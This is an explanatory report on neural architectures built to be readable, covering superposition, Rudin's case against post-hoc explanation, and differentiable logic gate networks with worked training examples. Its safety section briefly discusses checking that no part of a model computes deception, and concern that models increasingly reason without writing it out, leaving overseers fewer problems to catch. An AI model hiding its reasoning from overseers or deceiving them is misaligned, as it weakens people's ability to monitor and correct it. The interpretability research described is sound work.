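# Neural Architectures That Learn Readable Discrete Logic

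## Dense weights and the case for readable models

Neural networks that learn readable discrete logic are built so that a person can inspect the trained model directly. The model might be a diagram of logic gates, a list of if-then rules, or a language model with nearly all of its connections missing. Almost every neural network in use, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, instead stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, and nobody can work out what the network will do by reading them.

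Some researchers try to explain an ordinary network after training, an approach called post-hoc interpretability. Others build models that are interpretable by construction, meaning that they change the architecture or the training so that the finished model needs no second model to explain it. This report is about models of the second kind, and post-hoc interpretability is the rival approach throughout. A model counts as readable here only if a person can follow it from input to output in feasible time and predict what it does on new inputs.

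### What a dense layer computes

The basic part of nearly all neural networks is the dense layer. It turns one list of numbers into another. Each unit in the layer multiplies every input by a weight of its own, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer with n inputs and m units has n × m weights, which are called "dense" because nearly all of them are nonzero. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A program measures the error on some examples, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

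Suppose a ReLU unit has three inputs with weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.7. When all three inputs are 1, the total is −0.1 and the unit outputs 0. Raising the first weight to 0.85 doesn't change the output, because the total is still negative. If the second input is 0 instead, the original weights give an output of 0.4, and raising the first weight to 0.85 increases it to 0.45. The effect of the first weight therefore depends on the other inputs, and a real layer has hundreds or thousands of them. The first input is also usually the output of another such unit, so a reader has to understand the previous layer to know what 0.8 multiplies. Dense networks can be large even for modest tasks. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) compares its method with a dense network for recognising handwritten digits that had 22.6 million parameters.

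### Transformers and superposition

Language models use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which applies dense layers to each token's vector separately. Each adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which the layers pass information to each other. A final matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

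The residual stream makes single weights even less informative than in a plain dense layer. Suppose an early layer writes to the stream through a matrix W₁ and a later layer reads from it through W₂. The connection between them depends only on the product W₂W₁. If we multiply W₁ by a rotation R and W₂ by its inverse, the product becomes W₂R⁻¹RW₁, which still equals W₂W₁. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating all the matrices that read from or write to the stream changes practically every number in them without changing the model's behaviour, so a single entry has no fixed meaning.

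Inside an MLP layer, it makes sense to ask what a single neuron represents, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Some neurons in image models respond to one recognizable feature, such as a curve or a dog's snout. In language models, such neurons seem to be rare, and many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have units by spreading the features over overlapping sets of units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each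 feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when only one feature is present, a readout of its neighbour gives 0.31 instead of 0. Readouts of the two farther corners give −0.81, which a ReLU removes. These errors do little harm if features are rare and seldom occur together. Higher dimensions have far more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. When features outnumber neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, by the pigeonhole argument in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

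This makes the weights hard to read. A weight usually makes sense only when the two things it connects make sense, and a weight leaving a neuron with six unrelated meanings has six unrelated effects. Researchers dispute how much superposition explains about large models, and the toy result doesn't settle the question, because the experimenters chose the features themselves. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that researchers usually don't know the features of a trained network and have to estimate them. They also note that polysemantic neurons can appear without superposition, when feature directions are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons.

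"Toy Models of Superposition" lists three approaches: train models without superposition, find the feature directions in ordinary models after training, or combine the two. Elhage and colleagues thought the first was probably achievable but would greatly reduce performance for a given number of neurons. They give the example of a modestly famous person whose name appears less than once in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for that name would almost always be inactive. They were less sure how much performance would fall for a given amount of computation, since some architectures can skip most of the inactive neurons.

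### A circuit anyone can read

At the other extreme from the dense layer is the Boolean function, whose inputs and output are each 0 or 1. A truth table lists what it does for every possible input, and that list is all there is to know about it. This one covers two functions of the inputs A and B:

| Inputs | A AND B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0 | 1 |
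| A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 0 |

AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. Two inputs allow four combinations, so the truth table has four rows, and a function is a choice of 0 or 1 for each row. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. Two ignore both inputs and always give 0 or always give 1. Four depend on a single input (A, B, and their negations). The remaining ten are AND, OR, XOR, their negations NAND, NOR and XNOR, the implications "if A then B" and "if B then A", and the negations of those two implications. With three inputs there are 256 functions, and with five there are over four billion.

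A logic gate is a unit that computes one of the 16 functions, and a Boolean circuit is a set of gates wired together without loops. The table above describes the half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. In binary, 1 + 1 is 10, so the answer needs two digits. An XOR gate computes the right-hand digit and an AND gate computes the carry. Two half adders and an OR gate make a full adder, which also accepts a carry from the column to its right. A row of 32 full adders adds two 32-digit binary numbers with 160 gates.

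A 32-bit adder has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs, too many to test, but a reader can still know what it does on every one. The circuit is one five-gate block repeated 32 times, so it is enough to check the block's eight possible inputs and see how the carry passes from one block to the next. An engineer designed the adder to be repetitive, which helps, but a circuit found by gradient descent may not be.

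### Rudin's argument

The best-known argument for building readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones concerns decisions in courts and hospitals. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of what a black box does, as was usual at the time. If the imitation were perfect, the explanation could replace the black box. An explanation that is needed alongside a black box must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it matches the black box in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the judge or doctor relying on it can't tell which cases those are.

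Even an imitation that matches a model's outputs may rely on different variables. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the American data that Rudin worked with, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce the predictions of a model that doesn't. She thinks this misled the news organisation ProPublica about COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

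Rudin's alternative predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and otherwise predicts none. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules from data. On records from Broward County, Florida, their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin suspects that simple models often match complex ones. Her hypothesis is that many different models fit a finite set of data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. She also proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well.

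One weakness in the claim that a perfect explanation would be the model is that two descriptions can compute exactly the same function and still differ greatly in how hard they are to read. A compiled program and its source code differ in this way, and Elhage and colleagues used that comparison in 2021 to describe what they hoped to do with transformers. Rudin answers that in such a case the original was interpretable all along, but this is little help to someone who has only the compiled version. Whether a given network has a short, exact description, and how hard it would be to find, are empirical questions.

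The scope of Rudin's argument matters more. She was writing about high-stakes decisions, mainly ones made from tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or number of prior offences. Different algorithms tend to perform similarly on such data, so choosing a readable one sacrifices little performance. In her appendix, she names images and speech as fields where the choice of algorithm does affect performance. For images, she could point to networks that classify a bird by comparing its head or throat with stored pieces of training pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes from which her colleagues had derived them. She has no such example for a model that writes text.

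A token is a raw input, more like a pixel than a person's age. She usually judges the readability of a model for tables by how few terms it has, based on the finding that people can hold about seven things in mind at once, but no one expects a model of English to have seven terms. High-stakes and low-stakes uses are also harder to separate for language models. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial that also recommends readable models for serious decisions, gives handwriting recognition and online advertising as typical low-stakes uses, but one language model may draft a birthday message and a medical summary within the same minute. A readable language model isn't ruled out by these differences, but three rules matching COMPAS are no evidence that such a model could match a dense transformer, so that claim needs separate support.

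### Safety and speed

The usual reason for wanting readability is also different with language models. People worry more about what a model will do in situations nobody has tried than about justifying one decision to one defendant. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that the makers and users of large models still routinely discover abilities they hadn't known about, some of them harmful, years after training. Testing covers only a sample of possible inputs, but someone who understood the mechanism could work out the behaviour on the rest, as with the adder.

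"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) describes this hope in terms of features. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could begin to make claims about all of them, such as that no part of the network computes a certain kind of deception, and they might catch problems that no one had thought to test for. Elhage and colleagues add that such an account would have to hold on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. The adder makes this goal look a little easier than it is, because "correct addition" has an exact definition to check the circuit against, while "deception" so far has none.

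The need has since grown, while the largest efforts to interpret networks after training have scaled back their aims. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team, which long sought a full account of how networks work, now favours research likely to help within about 18 months. This is partly out of concern that models do more of their work without writing it down, so people will catch fewer problems by reading their outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, which Smith and seven co-authors describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Models built to be readable could still pursue a full account, but these changes are not evidence that they can provide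 one.

Most of the architectures that learn discrete logic were designed for speed rather than readability. A dense layer with m inputs and n units needs on the order of n × m multiplications, whereas a layer of n logic gates needs n operations that each take very little compute. Petersen and colleagues trained a network of 384,000 gates that recognised handwritten digits with 98.47% accuracy and took up 188 kilobytes. A dense network with 22.6 million parameters reached 98.40%, took up 86 megabytes, and needed about 300 times as long per image on the same kind of processor. Their abstract and conclusion are about efficiency, and they mention interpretability only when describing other people's work on small logic networks for patient care.

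Later work also emphasizes efficiency. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) begins with the rising cost of running models, and *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) begins with the efficiency of gate networks once they are trained. The 2024 network for classifying small colour photographs has 61 million gates, which would take a person almost two years to read at one gate per second without sleeping.

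Design choices that make a network faster can also make it harder to read. In the original gate networks, a random number generator picks the two units that feed each gate before training starts, and training (explained in the next section) chooses only which of the 16 functions the gate computes. This helps with speed and storage, because a program can regenerate all the wiring from a single number instead of storing it. But someone trying to read the trained network will find gates that combine two pixels from opposite corners of the picture only because the generator paired them.

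## How a network of logic gates is learned

Gradient descent works by making small adjustments, which logic gates don't allow. A gate's output jumps straight from 0 to 1, and there is no setting halfway between AND and XOR. Evolutionary methods, which make random changes and keep the ones that help, can search for small circuits, but every extra gate multiplies the number of possible circuits by 16. In 2022, Petersen and colleagues avoided both problems with a relaxation, a continuous version of the circuit that they trained by gradient descent and then rounded to real gates.

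### Wiring, inputs and outputs

The designer chooses the number of layers and the number of gates in each. The handwritten-digit network from the previous section has six layers of 64,000 gates. The wiring is random and stays fixed throughout training, and the first layer takes its bits directly from the image. The 784 pixels of a digit image form about 307,000 different pairs, so the 64,000 gates in the first layer cover at most about a fifth of them.

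Petersen and colleagues found that the method of picking pairs made little difference to accuracy, as long as it didn't pair only neighbours. Learning the connections would have required a further relaxation, which they expected to hurt performance. Some later networks do learn the connections, including those in *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026).

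Every input to the finished circuit must be a bit. For the digits, each pixel becomes either dark or light. CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. For these photographs, Petersen and colleagues compared each colour value with three thresholds (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) and recorded one bit per threshold, so a value of 0.6 became 1, 1, 0. Their larger networks used 31 thresholds.

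The last layer has many gates for each class because a single gate per class could output only a 0 or a 1, with no way to break ties. In the digit network, each digit has 6,400 of the 64,000 output gates, and the network predicts the digit whose group outputs the most ones. This counting step is fixed, and training changes only the gates before it.

### Turning gates into formulas

The relaxation has two parts. The first lets values inside the network be any number from 0 to 1, interpreted as the probability that a bit is 1. Suppose a gate's inputs are 1 with probabilities a and b, independently of each other. Then A AND B is 1 with probability ab, A OR B with probability a + b − ab, and A XOR B with probability a + b − 2ab. The other 13 functions have similar formulas, such as 1 − a + ab for "if A then B". When a and b are exactly 0 or 1, each formula matches its gate's truth table.

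Inside a network, a gate's inputs often aren't independent, so the formulas only approximate the probabilities. Suppose two gates pass on the same value a, and a gate in the next layer computes the XOR of their outputs. In a real circuit the result is always 0, because the two inputs are equal. The formula gives 2a − 2a², which is 0.5 when a is 0.5. The relaxed network is therefore not simply an average over the circuits it could become.

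These formulas have slopes, but they contain nothing to adjust, since the network still consists of fixed gates. The other part of the relaxation makes the choice of gate continuous. Each unit has 16 adjustable scores, one for each function, which start as random numbers. A formula called the softmax turns the scores w into probabilities p that are all positive and add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / (exp(w₀) + exp(w₁) + … + exp(w₁₅))

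The unit computes all 16 formulas on its two inputs and outputs their average, weighted by these probabilities:

h = p₀f₀(a, b) + p₁f₁(a, b) + … + p₁₅f₁₅(a, b)

During training, each unit is a mixture of all the gates, which makes training slow. The digit network took 5.3 hours to train, while the dense network with about the same accuracy took 0.4 hours.

The program adds up the fractional outputs in each class's group and divides the totals by a constant. Another softmax turns the results into a probability for each class. The loss is high when the correct class has a low probability, and gradient descent adjusts all the scores in the network to reduce the loss.

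### One gate worked through

Take a unit whose inputs are a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. Suppose its scores give AND a probability of 0.7, OR 0.2 and XOR 0.1, with a negligible amount left for the other 13 gates. The AND formula gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, OR gives 1.4 − 0.48 = 0.92, and XOR gives 1.4 − 0.96 = 0.44. The unit's output is

h = 0.7 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.564

To train the unit, we need to know how h responds to each score. Raising a gate's score raises that gate's probability and lowers all the others, because they have to add up to 1. With a softmax, the slope of pᵢ with respect to its own score is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the slope of any other pⱼ is −pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying each slope by the output of the gate it belongs to, and adding everything up, gives

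∂h/∂wᵢ = pᵢfᵢ − pᵢ(p₀f₀ + p₁f₁ + … + p₁₅f₁₅) = pᵢ(fᵢ − h)

Raising a gate's score increases the unit's output if that gate's own output is above the current average, and decreases it otherwise. The effect is proportional to the gate's current probability.

| Gate | Formula | Output f at (0.8, 0.6) | Probability p | p(f − h) | Output at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ab | 0.48 | 0.7 | −0.0588 | 1 |
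| OR | a + b − ab | 0.92 | 0.2 | +0.0712 | 1 |
| XOR | a + b − 2ab | 0.44 | 0.1 | −0.0124 | 0 |

Suppose the correct output is 0 and the loss is half the squared error, h²/2. The slope of the loss with respect to h is then h, or 0.564. Gradient descent moves each score against the slope of the loss, so with a learning rate of 1, the score of AND rises by 0.033, that of XOR rises by 0.007, and that of OR falls by 0.040. In a real network, the error signal comes from the later layers instead of from a target for this unit, but the rest of the calculation is the same.

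AND gains the most, even though XOR's output is closer to the target, because AND starts with seven times XOR's probability. AND keeps gaining until the unit's output falls below 0.48. The function that always gives 0 would be exactly right on this example, but its score would hardly move because its probability is almost zero. The gate a unit ends up with therefore depends partly on its random starting scores.

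The gates that feed this unit need an error signal too. The slope of h with respect to a is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48, and with respect to b it is 0.54. Both slopes are positive, so a target of 0 also pushes the two inputs down. Each input receives a signal only about half as strong as the one at the output, which becomes a problem in networks with many layers.

### Rounding to a circuit

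After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate. The 16 scores are no longer needed, and 4 bits are enough to record which function the unit computes.

In the worked example, the unit becomes an AND gate. If we also round its inputs, 0.8 and 0.6, to 1, it outputs 1. Before rounding, the output was 0.564, and training was pushing it towards 0. XOR would have given 0, the correct answer, but it gained much less than AND.

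*Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) separates the effect of choosing one gate from the effect of rounding the values. Keeping only AND changes the output from 0.564 to 0.48, and rounding the inputs then changes it from 0.48 to 1. In a whole network, the 0.8 comes from an earlier unit that is also a mixture. Once that unit keeps a single gate, it outputs 0 or 1, but not necessarily the value that rounding 0.8 would give. If the data are bits and every unit is a single gate, all the values in the network are bits, and the formulas agree with the truth tables. For such data, the whole change in output comes from replacing mixtures with single gates.

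The accuracy that a network loses in this step is its discretization gap. On the digits it was under 0.1 percentage points, which Petersen and colleagues attribute to most units having settled on one gate by the end of training. Units don't always settle. A mixture can lower the loss by blending several gates, none of which would do well alone, which Kim calls hedging. In one of Kim's tests on digit images, with the softmax set to produce flatter probabilities than usual, rounding lowered a six-layer network's accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. Several later training methods reduce the gap, some by using single gates during training as well.

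Even for one unit, the most probable gate isn't always the best replacement. Rüttgers and colleagues describe a unit that gives a probability of 0.4 to "A", which copies the first input, 0.3 to "B", which copies the second, and 0.3 to OR. For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. Rounding these outputs gives 0, 1, 1, 1, which is OR, but the standard procedure picks "A". This can happen because the 16 functions overlap. "A" and "B" each match OR for three of the four input pairs, so for those pairs their probability moves the unit's output toward OR's.

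Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves more generally that rounding can hurt performance even when every unit gives nearly all its probability to one gate. Gerlach constructs a series of ever larger networks in which those probabilities approach 1 and each relaxed network is the best possible one for its task. The rounded circuits still perform worse than the best available circuit by an amount that doesn't shrink. This is a worst case, and the digit network shows that the loss can be tiny in practice, but the rounded network still needs its own test. All the accuracies that Petersen and colleagues report come from rounded networks.

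### The first results

One test in the 2022 paper used the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A network of 1,280 gates reached 84.8% accuracy and took 5.1 nanoseconds per person on an ordinary processor. A dense network with 3,810 parameters reached 84.9% and took 635 nanoseconds. The gate network is faster partly because one instruction on a 64-bit number can evaluate a gate for 64 people at once. Logistic regression, which is little more than a single weighted sum, also reached 84.8%, in 63 nanoseconds. The result is therefore good evidence that gate networks are fast, but little evidence about whether they can learn anything difficult.

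Handwritten digits are harder, but a network of 384,000 gates reached 98.47%, about the same as the much larger dense network. The method did worse on CIFAR-10. The largest network, with 5.12 million gates, trained for 90 hours and classified 62.14% of the photographs correctly. A dense network reached only 50.79%, but it received coarser colours. The best dense network in the comparison, which had full colour and learned partly from another network's outputs, reached 74.3%. Adding gates no longer helped much, since a logic gate network a quarter of the size already reached 60.78%.

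In a much smaller test, training failed to find a short, exact circuit even though the task was itself a piece of logic. The MONK's problems are three artificial tasks, and in the second one the answer is "yes" when exactly two of six attributes have their first value. An engineer could build a circuit for this from 19 gates, with 17 to count the matching attributes and two to check that the count is 2. The learned network had 72 gates and was right 90.9% of the time. An older rule-learning program was right 69% of the time, while a small dense network got every case right. The learned network's random wiring may not have included the connections that a short, exact circuit needs.

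Petersen and colleagues counted the gates that a four-layer CIFAR-10 network had learned. AND, OR and their negations were common in the first layer, and XOR and XNOR were the most frequent in the last. In the middle layers, many units passed on one of their inputs or negated it. The wiring forces every signal to go through every layer, so a unit that copies its input lets a signal skip that layer's computation.

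### Gate trees, pooling and a better starting point

In their 2024 paper, Petersen and colleagues blamed the poor CIFAR-10 result on the random wiring, which was made without regard to where pixels are in the image. Ordinary image networks solve this with convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the image. The 2024 networks also use convolution, but build the pattern detectors from gates.

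Each detector is a tree of seven gates that takes eight bits from a three-by-three patch. Four gates combine the bits in pairs, two more combine those results, and a final gate produces the output. A random generator still picks the eight bits. Training determines the seven gates, and the same seven apply everywhere in the image.

After each layer of trees, OR pooling combines the results from each square of four neighbouring positions. It outputs 1 if the detector gave a 1 at any of the four, and it halves the image's width and height. For training, the relaxed form is the largest of the four values, which takes less computation than the probability formula. The detectors became less active during training, and the average after pooling settled at about a half, although so many ORs could in principle have filled the network with ones.

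The third change addresses the weakening error signal. The 16 functions form eight pairs of opposites, such as AND and NAND, and each pair's outputs always add up to 1. If all 16 probabilities were equal, a unit would output exactly 0.5 whatever its inputs, and no error signal would reach earlier layers. Rüttgers and colleagues show that random starting scores are close enough to equal for most of the signal to cancel out. According to Petersen and colleagues, the signal shrinks to 10–20% of its strength at every gate. Even at 20%, only about three parts in 100 billion would remain after 15 layers.

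The 2024 networks instead start every trainable gate as a near copy of its first input. The function "A" gets a score of 5 and the others get 0, which gives "A" a probability of about 90%. About 90% of the signal then passes through each gate, and a fifth of it is left after 15 layers. Petersen and colleagues call this residual initialization because it works like the residual connections in other networks, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Training can replace any copy with a more useful gate. A copy that remains after training is only a wire, and a program can remove it from the finished circuit.

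The largest of these networks reached 86.29% on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates. One with 28.9 million reached 84.99%, and the researchers retrained it without each of the new parts:

| Version of the 28.9-million-gate network | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 84.99% |
| Without OR pooling | 81.45% |
| Single gates in place of trees | 80.98% |
| Random starting scores | 76.18% |

Unlike the 2022 networks, both of these were also trained to imitate a conventional neural network's class scores, and they received images already processed by hand-designed detectors for edges and curves. A smaller version with 3.08 million gates reached 71.01% without either aid. It had fewer gates than the largest 2022 network and received coarser colours, so most of its nine-point advantage over that network probably comes from the new design.

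### Binary, ternary and lookup-table networks

Several other kinds of network use discrete values and are easy to confuse with logic gate networks. They differ in what is learned during training and in how many inputs each unit has.

| Network | What one unit computes | What training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gate network | One of 16 functions of two bits | Which function |
| Binary neural network | A sum over many inputs, each multiplied by −1 or +1 | The weights |
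| Ternary language model | A sum over many inputs, each multiplied by −1, 0 or +1 | The weights |
| Lookup-table network | Any function of k bits, for example six | The 2ᵏ entries of a table |

A binary neural network is an ordinary network whose weights are restricted to −1 or +1. If the inputs are also −1 or +1, each multiplication is equivalent to an XNOR, since the product is +1 exactly when the two numbers are equal, and adding the products amounts to counting ones. Engineers can therefore build such a network entirely from logic gates. *EI-DDLGN* (2026) distinguishes binary networks, which use fixed logical operations to approximate arithmetic, from logic gate networks, which learn the operations themselves.

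The arithmetic also needs many gates. Petersen and colleagues estimate about eight per weight, one for the XNOR and seven for the counting, so a unit with 1,000 inputs needs around 8,000. XNOR-Net, a binary network, scored 86.28% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 61-million-gate network, but would need 1.78 billion gates.

Language models have used ternary weights at a much larger scale. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with two billion parameters, trained on four trillion tokens, that performs about as well as leading open models of similar size that use ordinary weights. The "1.58" is the number of bits needed to choose among three values. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites a ternary reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, DeepGrove's Maple.

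Such models are still transformers with weight matrices. A weight of zero removes a connection, but each unit still adds up the values from all its remaining connections. In BitNet, these values are 8-bit whole numbers rather than single bits, according to *Bitnet.cpp* (2025). Coarser weights make a model smaller and reduce the computing resources needed to run it, but they don't give its units clear meanings or prevent superposition.

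Lookup-table networks are the networks most similar to logic gate networks. Each unit reads k bits and uses them as an address in a table, which holds a 0 or a 1 for every combination. A two-input table has four entries and is a logic gate. In *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks*, Bacellar, Susskind and colleagues (2024) train networks with larger tables, partly because the programmable chips they target are built from six-input tables.

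Petersen's method can't handle units of that size because it needs a score for every possible function, and there are 18.4 quintillion functions of six bits. Bacellar and colleagues instead train the table's 64 entries directly, and they also learn the wiring. A table lookup has no slope, so they estimate each input bit's effect by comparing the entries where that bit is 1 with those where it is 0, giving more weight to addresses close to the current one. Each unit can do more than a logic gate, so a network needs fewer of them, but each is harder to interpret because almost no six-input functions have familiar names, unlike most of the 16 two-input functions. A reader has to work from the 64 rows instead.

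## What makes a learned circuit readable

Anyone can read each 0 or 1 in a lookup table with 64 entries, but it is much less certain that anyone can understand a network of thousands of such tables or thousands of gates. Papers on logic networks often overlook this difference. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) concludes that people can directly interpret the decisions of networks that use Boolean operators instead of weighted sums. That may be true of a small network that predicts incomes from census data, but the operators alone don't guarantee it.

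### Four properties

People who call a circuit readable may mean any of four things. The circuit is discrete if every value in it is 0 or 1. It is sparse if each unit depends on only a few others. A person can follow it step by step if they can work out its output for a given input by hand in a reasonable time. A person understands it as a whole if they can predict and explain its output on new inputs without redoing the full calculation each time.

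A program can check whether a circuit is discrete and sparse, but the other two properties depend on the reader. A circuit can have any of the four properties without having them all. For example, a binary neural network is discrete, but each of its units may add up a thousand inputs. A weighted sum of three numbers is sparse and easy to follow, but its values aren't discrete.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean, and proposed more exact terms. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic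 transparency concerns the training method instead of the finished model. Training a linear model, for instance, provably leads to a single solution, even on new datasets.

Simulatability can refer to the size of a model or to the length of one calculation, and Lipton points out that these may differ greatly. A decision tree with 511 yes-or-no questions may need only nine of them for any one prediction. In a logic gate network, nearly every gate takes part in every prediction, so following one prediction means working through nearly the whole network.

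Decomposability is a separate requirement, because someone could step through a few hundred gates correctly without knowing what any of them is for. A decomposable circuit also needs meaningful inputs, and even then the obvious explanation of a part can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model may link vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other inputs show which people are old or have weak immune systems.

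Gate networks have little algorithmic transparency because their random wiring and starting scores affect the result. The finished circuit is no harder to read, but a reader who has understood one circuit may have to start again when someone retrains the network.

Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A "reasonable" time for a person to work through a model is subjective, but human abilities are limited enough that estimates should differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Logic gate networks vary in size by far more than that, so it makes sense to begin with the smallest.

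### A checkerboard in five gates

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule. At each step, the rule determines each cell's new state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) used logic gate networks to learn such rules in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*. Small networks compare a cell with its neighbours, and a larger update network combines the results with the cell's own bits to produce its next state. The researchers trained these networks with the relaxation described in the previous section.

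In one experiment, the automaton had to turn a 16 × 16 grid of random cells into a checkerboard within 20 steps. Each cell held eight bits, only one of which represented its colour. The loss compared the colours with the target only after the last step, so it did not specify what the grid should look like at earlier steps.

The update network alone had 2,816 gates. After training, only 22 gates in the whole system did anything other than copy one of their inputs. Miotti and colleagues then removed the gates that had no connection to the output. This left five gates, few enough that a reader could write out everything they do on a single page.

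Following the whole process takes longer, because five gates in 256 cells over 20 steps make 25,600 gate operations, or about seven hours at one per second. The model is tiny but the calculation is long, which is the reverse of Lipton's decision tree.

The researchers learned some things about the rule by running it. The pattern spreads from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favours a direction. The same gates produced a checkerboard on a grid four times as wide and high, given four times as many steps. When the researchers switched off a block of cells and later switched it back on, the pattern repaired itself. Someone who understood the rule as a whole could have predicted all this. With only five gates, a patient reader could probably work out the reasons afterwards.

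### The Game of Life in 336 gates

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton whose rule fits in one sentence. A cell is alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive now, or if exactly two are and the cell itself is alive. The new state depends on nine bits, which have 512 possible combinations. Miotti and colleagues trained a network on all 512, and the rounded circuit got every one right. On larger grids it produced well-known Life structures such as gliders, small shapes that travel across the grid.

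Of the 3,199 gates in this network, 336 did something other than copy an input. The researchers don't report removing unconnected gates as they did for the checkerboard, so some of the 336 may have no effect on the output. At one gate per second, a person could work through all 336 in under six minutes, so most people would consider the circuit simulatable. But the person would learn only whether one cell lives, given one particular neighbourhood.

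We do know exactly what this circuit does, since it matches the one-sentence rule in all 512 cases. We learned this without reading any gates, by testing every input against a rule we already had. Testing every input becomes impossible with a few dozen more input bits, though computers can sometimes prove facts about a circuit without trying them all, as the next section explains.

### Names, modules and reuse

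A circuit that people design for the same task looks very different. *Game of Life*, a write-up by programmers who had recently taken a course in computer arithmetic, counts the neighbours with the half adders and full adders from the start of this report. Two full adders and a half adder add up the eight neighbours in groups of three, three and two, giving three right-hand digits and three carries. Another full adder adds the three digits, and one more adds the three carries. The number of live neighbours is then

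count = 4x + 2(y + z) + w

where w and z are the digit and carry from adding the digits, and y and x are the digit and carry from adding the carries. A half adder has two gates and a full adder has five, so the counter has 22.

The count is 2 or 3 exactly when x is 0 and one of y and z is 1, but not both. If w is also 1, the count is 3 and the cell will live. If w is 0, the count is 2 and the cell will live only if it is alive already. With s for the cell's current state, this takes four more gates:

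next state = (y XOR z) AND (NOT x) AND (w OR s)

An inverted input doesn't need a separate gate, because "A and not B" is one of the 16 functions. The whole circuit has 26 gates, while the learned one has 336. But even a 336-gate circuit would be easy to read if it were organised like the smaller one. The smaller circuit's signals have names, such as "the number of live neighbours". Its two modules, one for counting and one for deciding, can be checked separately. It uses the full adder four times, but a reader only has to understand it once. To let cells survive with four neighbours, an engineer would change only the gates after the counter.

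The loss that Miotti and colleagues used depends only on how many cells are wrong, so training does not push the circuit towards any of this structure. The circuit may well count neighbours in some way, but parts of the count could be spread over many gates, each of which also does something else.

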